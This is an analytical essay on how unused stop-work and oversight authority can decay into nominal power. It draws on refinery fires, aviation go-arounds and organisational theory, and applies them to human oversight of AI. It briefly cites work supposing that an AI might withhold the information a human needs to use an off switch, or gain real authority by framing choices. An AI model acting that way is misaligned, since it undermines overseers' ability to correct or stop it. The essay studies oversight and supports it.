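# How unused safety authority becomes nominal, and whether human oversight of AI decays the same way

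## What does it mean for safety authority to become nominal?

Organisations that do dangerous work usually give somebody the power to stop it. This halt authority may belong to a worker on the site, a government inspector or a person who checks what a machine proposes. Many holders go for years without using it, which can mean that the work is safe. But long disuse may also cause holders to lose the will to use their authority, or the ability to tell when they should. Halt authority is nominal when its holder still has the right to stop the work but would not, or could not, do so when danger came.

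Companies and lawmakers now give people a similar role overseeing artificial intelligence, in which they are supposed to step in when an AI system goes wrong. Whether these overseers' power is real or only nominal depends on several things that people usually don't distinguish when they talk about "human oversight". Economists and sociologists distinguished some of them decades ago, when writing about companies, schools and hospitals.

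### Who can stop what

US federal regulations (eCFR) say that operators' procedures on offshore oil and gas facilities must let all personnel stop work or decline a task, "without fear of reprisal", when they face an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives a stop-work order must comply immediately. Only the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility can decide to resume work, and the operator must record that decision in writing. Companies in other industries have adopted similar policies, called stop-work authority.

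A regulator's power is broader and comes from outside. Under the mine-safety provisions of the U.S. Code, a government inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine how much of the mine it affects and order the operator to withdraw nearly everyone from that area. The order stands until an inspector determines that the danger is gone, unless the government or a reviewing body lifts it first. Because the order is mandatory once the inspector finds a danger, reluctance to close a mine would show up earlier, as a failure to find the danger.

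A person who reviews a machine's output has a narrower power, the override, which rejects or changes one output or action while the system carries on. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes this from a shutdown. Its provision on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists the ability to disregard, override or reverse a high-risk AI system's output, and separately lists the ability to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. (The Act applies only in part so far and takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026.) Many reviewers have only the override, but one person can hold both powers. In an air-traffic example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, controllers may ignore a recommendation and may also disable a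 malfunctioning system.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They attribute the gap to information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

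In their model the subordinate investigates a set of possible projects and learns what each is worth with probability *e*. The superior investigates too, and succeeds with probability *E*. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her. If she fails and he succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average; *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. She approves it, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. Her expected payoff is

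*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her own investigation.

She has formal authority throughout. He has real authority whenever she is uninformed and he is not.

Under the same formula, her incentive to look harder is (1 − *αe*)*B*, the difference between what she gets by choosing for herself and what she gets by relying on him. This is three quarters of *B* when *α* and *e* are both 0.5, but less than a tenth of *B* when both are 0.95. A superior therefore checks a diligent, well-intentioned subordinate less, and it is sensible for her to do so.

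Suppose a supervisor receives forty work plans a day and has time to examine ten. She knows that four of the forty contain a dangerous flaw, but she can't tell which four without examining them. Approving a sound plan is worth 1, approving a flawed one is worth −5, and refusing a plan is worth 0. Among the ten she examines, she finds and refuses one flawed plan on average. Each of the other thirty has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 if she approves it, which is better than refusing, so she approves them all, including three flawed ones on average. If the load doubles to eighty plans, with the same proportion flawed, and she can still examine only ten, seven flawed plans go through. The share of decisions she makes herself has fallen from a quarter to an eighth, although nobody has changed a rule or neglected a duty.

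Aghion and Tirole derive the same effect of overload from their model, and a related effect of urgency. When a superior has less time to decide, she investigates less thoroughly and is more likely to approve what she is given.

Their result assumes that an uninformed superior does at least as well by approving as by doing nothing. If the loss from a flawed plan in the example rises from 5 to 20, each unexamined plan has an expected value of −1.1, and the supervisor should refuse all thirty. Aghion and Tirole note a milder version of this limit. If some projects would do harm and the subordinate can supply verifiable evidence, the superior can withhold approval until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful ones. The limit matters for safety because halt authority exists for rare events with very large losses, where the case for approving in ignorance is weakest. So when a poorly informed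 overseer still approves everything, lack of information may only partly explain it. She may also approve because her employer would not tolerate thirty refusals a day.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the distinction between formal and real authority to a human with an off switch and a machine that acts strategically. It pointed out that the machine might have reason to withhold the information the human needs to use the switch. The ordinary version of the problem doesn't require strategic behavior. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

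To have real authority, a reviewer needs more than the power to sign off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse or stop an action. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds the ability to request further checks and to escalate, and notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines. A reviewer who lacks any of these requirements on her first day has authority that is nominal without having decayed.

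### Drift to the status quo

Aghion and Tirole's basic model can't show authority decaying over time, because each party investigates once and somebody decides once. When they do discuss time, they suppose that superiors get better at monitoring as they gain experience of their subordinates, which would increase control. For an unused power to weaken, some other effect would have to outweigh this one.

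"Drift to the status quo" here means a gradual change after which continuing needs no justification and stopping needs a great deal. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term, and it leaves open what causes the change and whether it happens at all.

Aghion and Tirole describe another arrangement, contingent delegation, that makes the idea more precise. The subordinate starts work without asking. The superior may evaluate the work afterwards and stop it, but stopping has drawbacks, so she does it only when the benefit outweighs them. Most halt authority works much like this, which implies that a sensible holder will let small problems pass. Drift would be an increase in the drawbacks, or in the holder's estimate of them, with each uneventful month. By the third year, the holder would need a good justification for a stop that needed none in the first week, even though the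 hazard was the same.

Written rules can instead place the burden on the decision to proceed. Under the offshore rule, a worker may stop at once, but the decision to resume must be put in writing. Approval gates go further and make "stopped" the default, because a machine cannot act until a person agrees. But practice can reverse a default even if the rule stays the same. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a gate provides no oversight at all when people routinely approve what comes through it.

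Drift in this sense concerns the holder's willingness to call a halt and her standing, meaning whether other people will obey her, believe her and forgive the delay. She cannot establish her standing alone. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, concluded that stopping for safety depends on the context in which workers decide as well as on their individual willingness.

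Practice loss is a different kind of damage, in which the overseer's attention, judgement or skill declines from lack of exercise. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make this decline central to their argument about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended use of AI wears away the capacities a person needs to supervise it. This is a position paper, so the claim needs testing against the studies it draws on.

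A person can suffer either kind of loss without the other. A veteran may recognise the danger but keep quiet because nobody has stopped the line in ten years and she does not want to be the one who does. Her replacement may be willing to stop the line but miss the danger. The two cases look the same from outside because the work continues in both.

### Four explanations of a power that nobody uses

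A commentary from IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, describes a safety manager at a construction company who credited its stop-work policy with improving its safety record. He had proposed the policy when he joined the company about ten years earlier. He could not recall anyone ever stopping work, though workers had told him of conversations with one another about safety. He may have been right about the policy, but his account does not show it, because at least four different histories could have left him with no stoppages to recall.

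The power may have decayed. Workers would once have used it, and after years of disuse they no longer would, or no longer could.

Safety authority may have been ceremonial from the start. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Their examples include safety departments and safety rules such as No Smoking signs, which a company needs, "regardless of their enforcement", to avoid a charge of negligence. Such an organisation then separates the structure from the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and keeps inspection to a minimum because it might reveal the gap. They do not regard this as fraud, because people inside and outside the organisation assume in good faith that everyone is doing the job properly, and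 this assumption keeps the organisation running. Meyer and Rowan also expect ceremony to be common where outsiders find results hard to evaluate. Safety results are often hard to evaluate, since a year without accidents may be due to effective controls or to luck.

A safety power may go unused because hazards were few or other controls caught them first. It may also have deterred people from proposing dangerous jobs because they expected a refusal. Or its holder may deliberately save her interventions for important matters, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping because she has kept the ability to intervene.

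Stop-work authority can also look unused because people often stop work but call it something else. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes repair crews at a water utility who often broke off jobs and handed them to a better-equipped crew. The crews saw this as doing the job properly and did not count it as a safety decision. A search of the company's records for uses of stop-work authority could easily have missed these cases.

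These histories can also follow one another. The claim that disuse weakens a power requires such a sequence, in which nobody needs the power for a long time and it decays as a result.

### What would tell them apart

To tell the four apart, an organisation can measure the share of dangerous situations in which the holder stopped the work, repeating the measurement from the time she received the power. A count of stops at one moment is not enough. If real dangers are too rare to measure this way, the organisation can run seeded tests, in which it plants harmless cases that ought to trigger a stop and checks whether they do.

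| Explanation | Response to real hazards over time | Repeated seeded tests |
|---|---|---|
| The power decayed | Holders stopped work at first and later let similar hazards pass | Results start well and get worse |
| It was ceremonial from the start | Holders let hazards pass from the beginning | Results are poor from the first test, or management avoids testing |
| Nobody needed it | Few hazards arise, and holders act on those that do | Results stay good |
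| People stop informally | Formal stops are rare, but crews pause, change or hand over risky jobs | Someone deals with the problem without invoking the formal power |

Seeded tests can also distinguish lost willingness from lost practice if someone asks the overseer afterwards what she saw. If she noticed the planted hazard but didn't intervene, the problem is her willingness or her standing. If she never noticed it, lost practice is the more likely explanation, though a bad display or an impossible workload would cause the same miss.

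Refusal counts are especially easy to misread. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as a measure of real authority, but add that the count must be corrected for self-censorship by subordinates who know what will be rejected. A falling refusal rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking proposals, or it may mean that the proposals have improved, partly because she used to refuse the bad ones. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many bad proposals reached her.

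If holders of safety authority start catching a smaller share of hazards, disuse is not necessarily the cause. The supervisor with eighty plans catches a smaller share than she did with forty because of the volume. Staff turnover, a faster production schedule or a more opaque machine could also lower the share. A convincing test would compare overseers with similar training, workloads and hazards who differ in how recently they had reason to stop something. If those who had gone longest without a reason to stop something did worse, and improved again after practice, disuse would be the likely cause.

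## Do people who may stop dangerous work actually stop it?

Of the industries that authorize people to stop dangerous work, airlines come closest to counting both how often danger arises and how often people stop, because aircraft record the details of every landing. In other industries, the evidence comes from accident investigations, surveys and fieldwork, which explain why people continue despite danger better than they measure how often it happens.

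### The leak at the Richmond refinery

At about 3:50 p.m. on 6 August 2012, an operator at Chevron's oil refinery in Richmond, California, found a puddle of what looked like diesel. It was dripping from an insulated pipe overhead, at about forty drops a minute. The oil inside was at roughly 640°F (340°C), about hot enough to catch fire without a spark. The operator saw that nobody could isolate the pipe from the rest of the unit, so the only way to stop the flow was to shut the unit down, which takes hours.

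According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), the first supervisors to arrive thought the leak was serious but not bad enough for a shutdown. About forty people gathered at the pipe over the following hours. Inspectors told them that corrosion was thinning the pipe's wall, but that recent measurements indicated it would last until 2016. The group concluded that a local problem, such as rubbing against a support, had probably caused the leak, and that a contractor might be able to clamp it. To find the hole, they first had to strip off the insulation.

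Firefighters on the ground pulled at the insulation with a hooked pole and gave up when the pipe moved. Contractors then built a scaffold under the leak. As two firefighters cut away the metal covering, white vapour came out, and then the oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Their colleagues put out the fire and kept removing insulation with fire hoses until oil was spraying from the pipe. Managers did not order a shutdown until then. A cloud of hot vapour engulfed nineteen employees and ignited at about 6:30. Eighteen of them had just escaped, and the other, a firefighter inside a fire engine, got out through the flames in protective clothing. Over the following weeks, more than 15,000 members of the public went to nearby medical facilities with complaints such as breathing problems and chest pain.

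Chevron's policy gave everyone the authority and responsibility to stop unsafe work. Nobody formally used that authority that afternoon, although the Board found there had been time for an emergency shutdown, or at least to make the unit much safer. Some people at the pipe were uneasy, and some recommended a shutdown but left the decision to the managers present. One told investigators: "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions." Another suggested stopping to reconsider, but managers said this was an emergency and the job had to be done at once. Everyone else seemed to agree, and the worker gave up: "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

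Both of these workers had noticed the danger. They had formal authority to stop the job but only gave advice, so the real authority stayed with the managers.

Yet Richmond's workers did use their stop-work authority on other occasions. They had stopped jobs when someone skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment, worked in unsafe weather or took too few precautions at height. The Board found that the difficulty arose with leaks, vibrations and similar problems with the process itself, especially where a shutdown was at stake. A missing harness is easy to see and takes minutes to fix. At the leaking pipe, people disagreed about the cause, and stopping meant contradicting managers and halting production on a judgement that others could second-guess afterwards. Stop-work authority can therefore be nominal for large hazards even when workers use it for small ones, and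 a company that counted only the number of stops might have missed this.

The Board listed several reasons why such policies fail. Workers may believe that the decision belongs to someone more senior, hesitate to delay the job, or fear reprisal. In a group, they may keep their doubts to themselves because the others seem to agree. The authority is also needed only after other safeguards have failed, often in the stress of an emergency. Since the fire, Chevron has adopted a protocol that specifies in advance which leaks require a shutdown.

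The Board had reached similar conclusions thirteen years earlier. In February 1999, a fire at Tosco's Avon refinery, also in California, killed four people and critically injured another. Tosco's managers said that the workers, who were replacing a pipe, had the authority to stop the job and should have done so. The Board's investigators answered that stop-work authority was desirable but prevented fewer accidents than good planning. Once a job is under way, the pressure to finish it grows, and idle contractors and equipment cost money. A worker who wants to stop may also have to defy a supervisor's direct instructions.

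Tosco's defence suggests that a stop-work policy can be useful to an employer even if nobody stops work. Havinga and colleagues note that companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe jobs. The pledge turns permission to stop work into a duty, and lets the employer hold the worker accountable after an accident.

### What workers say they do

Accident reports overrepresent failures to stop work, since a leak that somebody dealt with in time rarely gets a long investigation. Surveys can also cover ordinary days. The Board cites a 2010 study in which the RAD Group surveyed 2,600 workers, most of them in oil and gas services. The workers said they intervened directly in 39% of the unsafe acts they saw on the job. Those who held back mainly worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, or doubted that they could stop the act.

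The 39% covers only unsafe acts that someone recognised as unsafe, so it is not the share of all hazards that workers catch. It also depends on memory, and workers may remember confronting a colleague more easily than letting something pass. They may also want to appear responsible. Both effects would raise the figure, but some workers may not count a quick warning as an intervention, which would lower it.

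The reasons they gave are more informative than the percentage. Both concern dealing with the other person, which a company policy does little to make less awkward. But a single survey can't show whether workers have become less likely to intervene, because their answers would be the same whether the rate had always been about 39% or had fallen from, say, 80%.

### Landings that pilots could abandon

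Aviation offers much better numbers. Pilots who don't like how a landing is developing can perform a go-around: they add power, climb away and either try again or divert to another airport. Airlines define a stable approach by the aircraft's speed, rate of descent, flight path, engine thrust, and flap and landing gear positions. Most airlines require a go-around if the approach is not stable by a set height, often 1,000 feet. Pilots therefore have a duty as well as the authority to abandon an unstable approach, and flight data can show whether they did.

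Flight crews may abandon an unstable approach and go around, but they rarely do. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, says that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in 95 to 97% of those. The often-quoted figure that 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around is thus the low end of a 3 to 5% range. Organisations that had tracked the rate gave the project the same range off the record, except for a couple of airlines that reported nearly 100%.

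Another figure in the same report makes this range plausible. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around on 0.29% of approaches. If 4% of those approaches were unstable and every go-around followed an unstable approach, crews would have gone around in about 7% of unstable cases. The true share must be lower, because crews also go around for other reasons, such as another aircraft on the runway.

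The exact share depends on what counts as unstable. Data4Safety's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from a European programme that pools airline data, explains that the industry uses many criteria. Its own method requires three deviations above 500 feet, but only one below. Most airline policies require a go-around after a single deviation, while many airlines' monitoring software reports an approach only if there were at least two. A looser definition probably makes compliance look worse, because it adds many mild cases in which pilots have less reason to go around.

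To learn why pilots continue, the project surveyed 2,340 of them about a recent unstable approach or go-around. About half had experienced both in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to describe one or the other. Pilots recalling a go-around rated the situation 4.2 on average on a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable it had seemed, while those recalling a landing from an unstable approach rated it 2.4.

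Fear of punishment, which mattered at Richmond, seems to explain little here. Only 3 to 7% of pilots, depending on the group, said their company reprimanded crews for going around, while 43 to 50% said it reprimanded them for continuing. Support from the other pilot mattered more. Among pilots describing a go-around, 56% recalled someone urging the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those describing a landing. Many of those who continued later doubted their decision. They rated their agreement that it was right at 3.5 out of 6, compared with 5.7 among those who had gone around.

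Choosing at random whether a pilot recalls a go-around or a landing rules out the possibility that cautious pilots described one and bold pilots the other, but it doesn't make the events themselves alike. The go-arounds more often involved wind shear or poor visibility, so some of them were probably more dangerous. Pilots who landed safely may also recall less danger than they felt at the time.

Many pilots also thought the rule too strict. Those who found their company's criteria unrealistic generally believed that an aircraft did not need to be stable until somewhere between 650 and 800 feet. Blajev and Curtis partly agreed, and proposed new criteria that would avoid go-arounds for very low-risk approaches. Some pilots who broke the rule by landing therefore had no need to go around.

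As a group, though, these landings are much more dangerous than others. *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a notice to airlines from the United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority, reports data from 2024 and 2025 in which approaches that crews continued while unstable were 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, usually a hard landing or a tail strike. The notice does not give the underlying rates, and according to it, many such landings pass without incident.

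Airline managers seemed largely unaware of how rarely crews followed the policy. Only 14 of the 128 managers in a companion survey put their own airline's compliance rate below 10%, the range that Blajev and Curtis treated as correct. Fewer than a fifth of the people who opened the survey completed it, and the researchers suspected that those who did were more concerned about the problem than most. A rule that managers believe in but crews seldom follow resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

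### How well pilots fly a rare manoeuvre

Go-arounds have dangers of their own. According to Blajev and Curtis, a short-haul pilot may fly one or two a year and a long-haul pilot one every two to three years. About one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. This figure may overstate the risk if crews are more likely to report a go-around that went badly.

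The project also reviewed 64 go-arounds that accident investigators had examined between 2000 and 2012. It judged 43 of them risky and attributed the risk in 34 of those to pilots mismanaging or mishandling the manoeuvre. Failing to start the climb effectively was twice as common as losing control of the flight afterwards. High-risk cases were more likely than moderate-risk ones to have come as a surprise.

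These findings are compatible with skill fading without practice, but they don't demonstrate it. At least one pilot had little relevant experience in 80% of the go-arounds that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft, compared with 60% of those that carried no risk. Experience meant hours in that type of aircraft, in command or in a multi-pilot crew. It didn't measure how recently a pilot had practised a go-around, and a pilot with thousands of hours might not have flown one for years.

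Comparing pilots who go around often with those who do so less often would be a better test. Crews of twin-aisle jets, which airlines use mostly for long-haul flights, exceeded the speed limit for extended flaps in 3.4% of their go-arounds, compared with 2.4% for crews of single-aisle jets. We would expect this difference if pilots lose skill without practice, but the aircraft also handle differently, and the 3.4% represents only about ten events.

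Pilots rated their confidence in flying a go-around at about 5.3 out of 6, whether they had gone around or continued the approach. If their skill had declined, they either had not noticed or had continued for other reasons. The Civil Aviation Authority still tells airlines that low confidence is no reason to continue a landing. It adds that practising go-arounds only from the standard point, fully prepared, does not reproduce the situations in which the decision is hardest.

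### Crews that stop all the time

The repair crews that Havinga and colleagues studied at a water utility, by contrast, often stopped work. During three months of fieldwork, the lead researcher went out with six crews, some of them a single operator with a truck. On more than half of the days he spent with crews, the crew stopped at least one job. The single operators handed over at least part of almost half the jobs he observed.

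Most of the reasons were practical. Another crew had better tools or more people, the job would outlast the shift, or the repair would cut off customers' water around dinner time. He saw a requirement on a safety checklist lead to a stop only once. An operator realised a job was inside a railway corridor and called for a rail observer, as the checklist required, but the operator had not opened the checklist first.

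Checklists otherwise had little effect, because stopping would not have solved the problem. All but one of the crews said that some item on that day's checklists was impossible to carry out, but they went ahead because the next crew would have had the same equipment and met the same obstacle. Stopping made sense to them when it led to a better way of doing the job.

Stopping was also easy for the person who did it. The dispatchers expected crews to return some jobs and did not ask them to justify it. Operators said that colleagues had stopped because of fatigue and that nobody had punished them. Havinga and colleagues thought each handover was easier because handovers were so frequent. If so, stopping might become harder where people seldom do it. But the researchers did not follow a crew through a long period without stops, and crews may instead stop often because stopping is easy.

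Even here, crews were less willing to stop when customers had no water, when they would have to leave an open hole in the ground, or when no other crew was free to take over an urgent job. These conditions are closer to those at Richmond, where there was no second crew and stopping the work meant shutting down the unit.

The study also counted any job that a crew considered leaving or left unfinished as a decision about stopping, whether or not anyone was at risk. So it shows that people can stop work routinely, but not what share of serious hazards led them to stop.

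Two other studies suggest that informal stopping exists in more hazardous workplaces. For a master's thesis, *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six employees with experience of safety-critical industries in western Canada. He concluded that formal stoppages brought bureaucracy and a possible reprimand. Workers stopped unsafe jobs by casually telling a colleague that he was standing in harm's way. Even this carried some risk, because the company might log the exchange as a near miss in its reporting system. Six interviews can show that this happens, but not how common it is.

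Weber and colleagues, whose focus groups inspired the water-utility study, were less dismissive of formal policies. Their participants said a policy or procedure gave them something to point to when they wanted to stop work. They also described barriers to stopping, including fear of how others would respond, disagreement about the risk, doubts about their own credibility and job insecurity. Both findings can be true, since a worker who never fills in a stop-work form may still find it easier to speak up because the form exists.

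### Non-use or decline?

Most of this evidence shows that at a particular time people did not use their authority to halt work, but not that they had used it more before. Only a few of the sources compare anything over time, and none of them links a decline to disuse.

Perhaps the best evidence that people become less willing to stop dangerous work comes from the Richmond refinery, which surveyed its staff about safety in 2008 and 2010. In 2008, 95% of operators and mechanics thought that people should stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but 68% said that they would. Among managers and engineers, the share who said they would fell from 77% in 2008 to 64% in 2010. Over the same period, the share of operators and mechanics who thought that stopping work "could get you in trouble" rose from 7% to 12%. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that employees had become less willing to use their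 authority.

The Board called both changes statistically significant, but the evidence for the first is weak. Only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two percentages runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 2. The increase in operators and mechanics who expected trouble is better supported because several hundred of them answered each time.

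Disuse is also not the obvious explanation, because workers at Richmond were using their authority for smaller matters and had other reasons to lose faith in it. In April 2010, a pipe carrying hot jet fuel began to leak in another part of the refinery. The operators there expressed serious concerns about keeping the unit running, but it ran for two more days, until the leak became much worse. Workers who see others ignore a warning may conclude that warnings are pointless, even if they gave one recently themselves. The Board does not say whether the 2010 survey came before or after this leak.

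In aviation, Blajev and Curtis reported that compliance had been low and steady for many years, and they did not describe an earlier period in which most crews obeyed the rule. A low, steady rate is at least as consistent with a rule that most crews never followed as with one they stopped following before anyone measured compliance. An older study found that crews had started a go-around in 17% of 76 accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. That figure can't serve as a baseline for the 3% rate among all unstable approaches, because it covers only flights that went wrong.

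The most recent evidence suggests a change for the worse. In August 2026, the Civil Aviation Authority said that occurrence reports and airline data showed an increase in the number of unstable approaches that crews continued to a landing. But that number would also rise if there were more flights, if more approaches became unstable or if crews reported them more often. FlightGlobal reported, for example, that the rate of unstable approaches rose when the pandemic reduced air traffic, and that the airline association IATA had offered no explanation. To show that pilots had become less willing to stop, the Authority would need to publish the share of unstable approaches that ended in a go-around each year.

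## Why would a power grow harder to use the longer it goes unused?

Disuse itself could plausibly make people less willing to stop dangerous work, though neither the refinery surveys nor the flight data can show whether it does. Suppose a chemical plant authorises its control-room operators to shut down the process, and several years pass without a shutdown. An operator who now wants one can't cite a recent case in which a colleague shut down over a similar reading and nobody minded. Her managers can point to every day the plant ran safely, so they expect her to prove that today is different.

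She will struggle to prove it, because the production lost in a shutdown shows up in that week's accounts, but if the shutdown prevents an explosion, nobody learns that there would have been one. Successful safety work therefore tends to look unnecessary. The sociologist Freudenburg (1992), in *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, observed that only a disaster can prove beyond dispute that an organisation needed its precautions.

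Planners then adjust to a plant that never stops. They promise deliveries on that assumption, keep less stock and give up the spare crew. Each decision makes sense while the plant keeps running, but together they make the next shutdown more expensive. This gives operators another reason to avoid a shutdown, and after a few more years they have even less precedent for ordering one.

### A threshold for stopping

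A simple calculation shows how this loop might work. Say that an operator sees a warning sign and puts the chance of disaster at *p*. If she lets the process run, she expects a loss of *p* × *L*, where *L* is the cost of a disaster. If she stops it, she avoids that loss but pays *C*, the cost of the shutdown, and *B*, the blame she expects to receive. She therefore stops when

*p* × *L* > *C* + *B*.

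Let *L* be 1,000 and *C* be 10. If nobody would blame her, *B* is 0, and she stops whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. If the expected blame matters to her as much as four shutdowns, *B* is 40, and she waits until the chance exceeds 5%, even though the hazard and her judgement of it are the same.

People who stop an operation are likely to be blamed because most justified stops look like mistakes afterwards. When the chance of disaster is 5%, 19 stops in 20 prevent nothing, and at 1%, 99 in 100 prevent nothing. Freudenburg noted that people hesitate to risk a reputation for crying wolf even when a problem has a 30% chance of happening.

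Rarer use can raise *B* in several ways. A manager who sees ten shutdowns a year will probably treat the next one as routine, whereas the first in five years calls for an investigation. The operator has no earlier case to compare with hers, and she looks timid beside colleagues who kept the plant running through similar readings. This can happen without anyone threatening her. Freudenburg pointed out that employees who fear losing their jobs may take the same risks they would if managers had actually ordered them to ignore safety.

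To follow the loop over time, suppose an ordinary year brings twenty warning signs: ten with a 0.5% chance of disaster, five with 2%, three with 4% and two with 8%. Suppose also that *B* equals 80 divided by the number of stops in the previous year, so blame doubles when stops halve. Like the other numbers, this rule is invented for illustration.

| Stops last year | Blame (*B*) | Chance of disaster needed to justify a stop | Stops in the next ordinary year |
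|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1.8% | 10 |
| 5 | 16 | 2.6% | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 3% | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| 1 | 80 | 9% | 0 |

Operators who stop ten times a year will keep doing so. But suppose a lucky year brings few hazards and they stop only four times. When the usual hazards return, they expect more blame for stopping, so they let the 2% cases pass. They then settle at five stops a year. If they had stopped only once in the lucky year, they would not stop at all the next year, and their authority would be nominal. In both cases, the lucky year does lasting damage even though nobody ignores a warning that year.

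This leaves the plant worse off. With ten stops a year, shutdowns cost 100 and the remaining risk costs 50 on average, for a total of 150. With two stops, the total is 290. Yet about three years in four would pass without a disaster, and managers could easily take those years as confirmation that the extra shutdowns were unnecessary.

All this depends on the assumption that blame rises as stops become rarer. If *B* stayed at 8 however rarely operators stopped, they would return to ten stops a year as soon as the hazards returned. Blame might even fall with disuse, because managers may take a warning more seriously from someone who seldom gives one. The water-utility crews handed over frequently and with ease, but that is only weak evidence that blame rises with rarity.

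### Quiet years and tolerated warnings

Freudenburg's "atrophy of vigilance" is the established theory closest to this loop. He expected attention to safety to decline even in organisations with an above-average commitment to it. People become bored and complacent when nothing goes wrong. Managers who need to save money protect production and trim safety, because hardly any organisation exists to be safe. Departments also begin to pursue whatever they can count. A regulator, for example, may count the rules it has issued instead of checking whether plants have become safer.

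His main example is the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that ran onto a reef off Alaska just after midnight on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. More than 8,000 tankers had used the port over the previous dozen years without a catastrophe. According to news reports that Freudenburg quotes, the authorities and companies had meanwhile gradually dismantled their precautions. The Coast Guard shortened the distance over which local pilots had to guide departing tankers, cut its radar staff from 60 to 36 and reduced the radar's power. Alyeska, the oil company consortium that ran the terminal, disbanded its emergency response team. That night the captain was in his quarters, a third mate had control of the ship, and the Coast Guard staff on duty were not watching the radar.

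The clean record was evidence of safety, but weaker than it looked. Eight thousand safe passages rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance of disaster greater than about 1 in 2,700 per passage. At that rate, a port with this much traffic would still have a disaster about every four years. Some of the passages also took place in years when the precautions were stronger, so the record could not show that the port was safe without them.

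The *Valdez* case doesn't separate the effect of disuse from that of tight budgets, however. Oil prices crashed in 1986, and budget cuts put the state agency that supervised Alyeska on a four-day week. Organisations short of money might have made the same cuts even if they had recently had an accident. Freudenburg's graph shows vigilance falling slowly between accidents and jumping after each one, but it only illustrates his idea and contains no data.

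The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process, which she called the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her book studies the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, summarise the process as people gradually coming to regard a practice that violates safety norms as normal because it has repeatedly not ended in disaster.

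For years before the Challenger accident, engineers had openly recorded erosion of the O-rings, which sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, people at NASA took the flight as further evidence that the seals were safe enough. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued unsuccessfully for a delay because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail in the cold. According to Barkett and colleagues, NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by then people who wanted to stop one had to prove it was unsafe.

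That is pure drift to the status quo, but disuse doesn't explain it well. Barkett and colleagues attribute the reversal to pressure from a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. NASA was evidently using its power to delay launches regularly, though it had not stopped flying because of the O-rings.

The two theories therefore start from different histories. In Alaska, thousands of tankers came and went without serious trouble, and people forgot why they needed to watch them. At NASA, the trouble kept appearing, and each safe return gave managers a precedent for continuing. To judge how much its unused power has weakened, an organisation would need to know which kind of history it has had. Years without warnings leave people with no experience of stopping, which is probably easier to correct than years of experience in overriding warnings.

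### Drift that needs no disuse

In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, a US Army officer, explains how two American fighter jets came to shoot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 peacekeepers (ISHN, *Catch the invisible drift*). Part of Snook's explanation is "practical drift", in which daily practice slowly separates from written procedure. People discover that they can't follow every rule and still do the job, so they work around some of them (Maritime Safety Innovation Lab, *The Anatomy of Drift*).

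Halt authority could drift in the same way. The written rule might let any operator shut down the plant, while the crew's habit is to phone the supervisor first. On an ordinary day the habit does no harm and probably prevents some needless shutdowns. Because no emergency tests the written rule, nobody discovers that the crew has stopped following it. The crew drifts from the rule because phoning first is convenient, and disuse helps to hide the change.

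The safety researcher Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, proposed a more general theory. He pictured work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe work. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers push them away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and they move away from exhaustion by saving effort. Both pressures push them towards the safety boundary, which they often can't see until they have crossed it.

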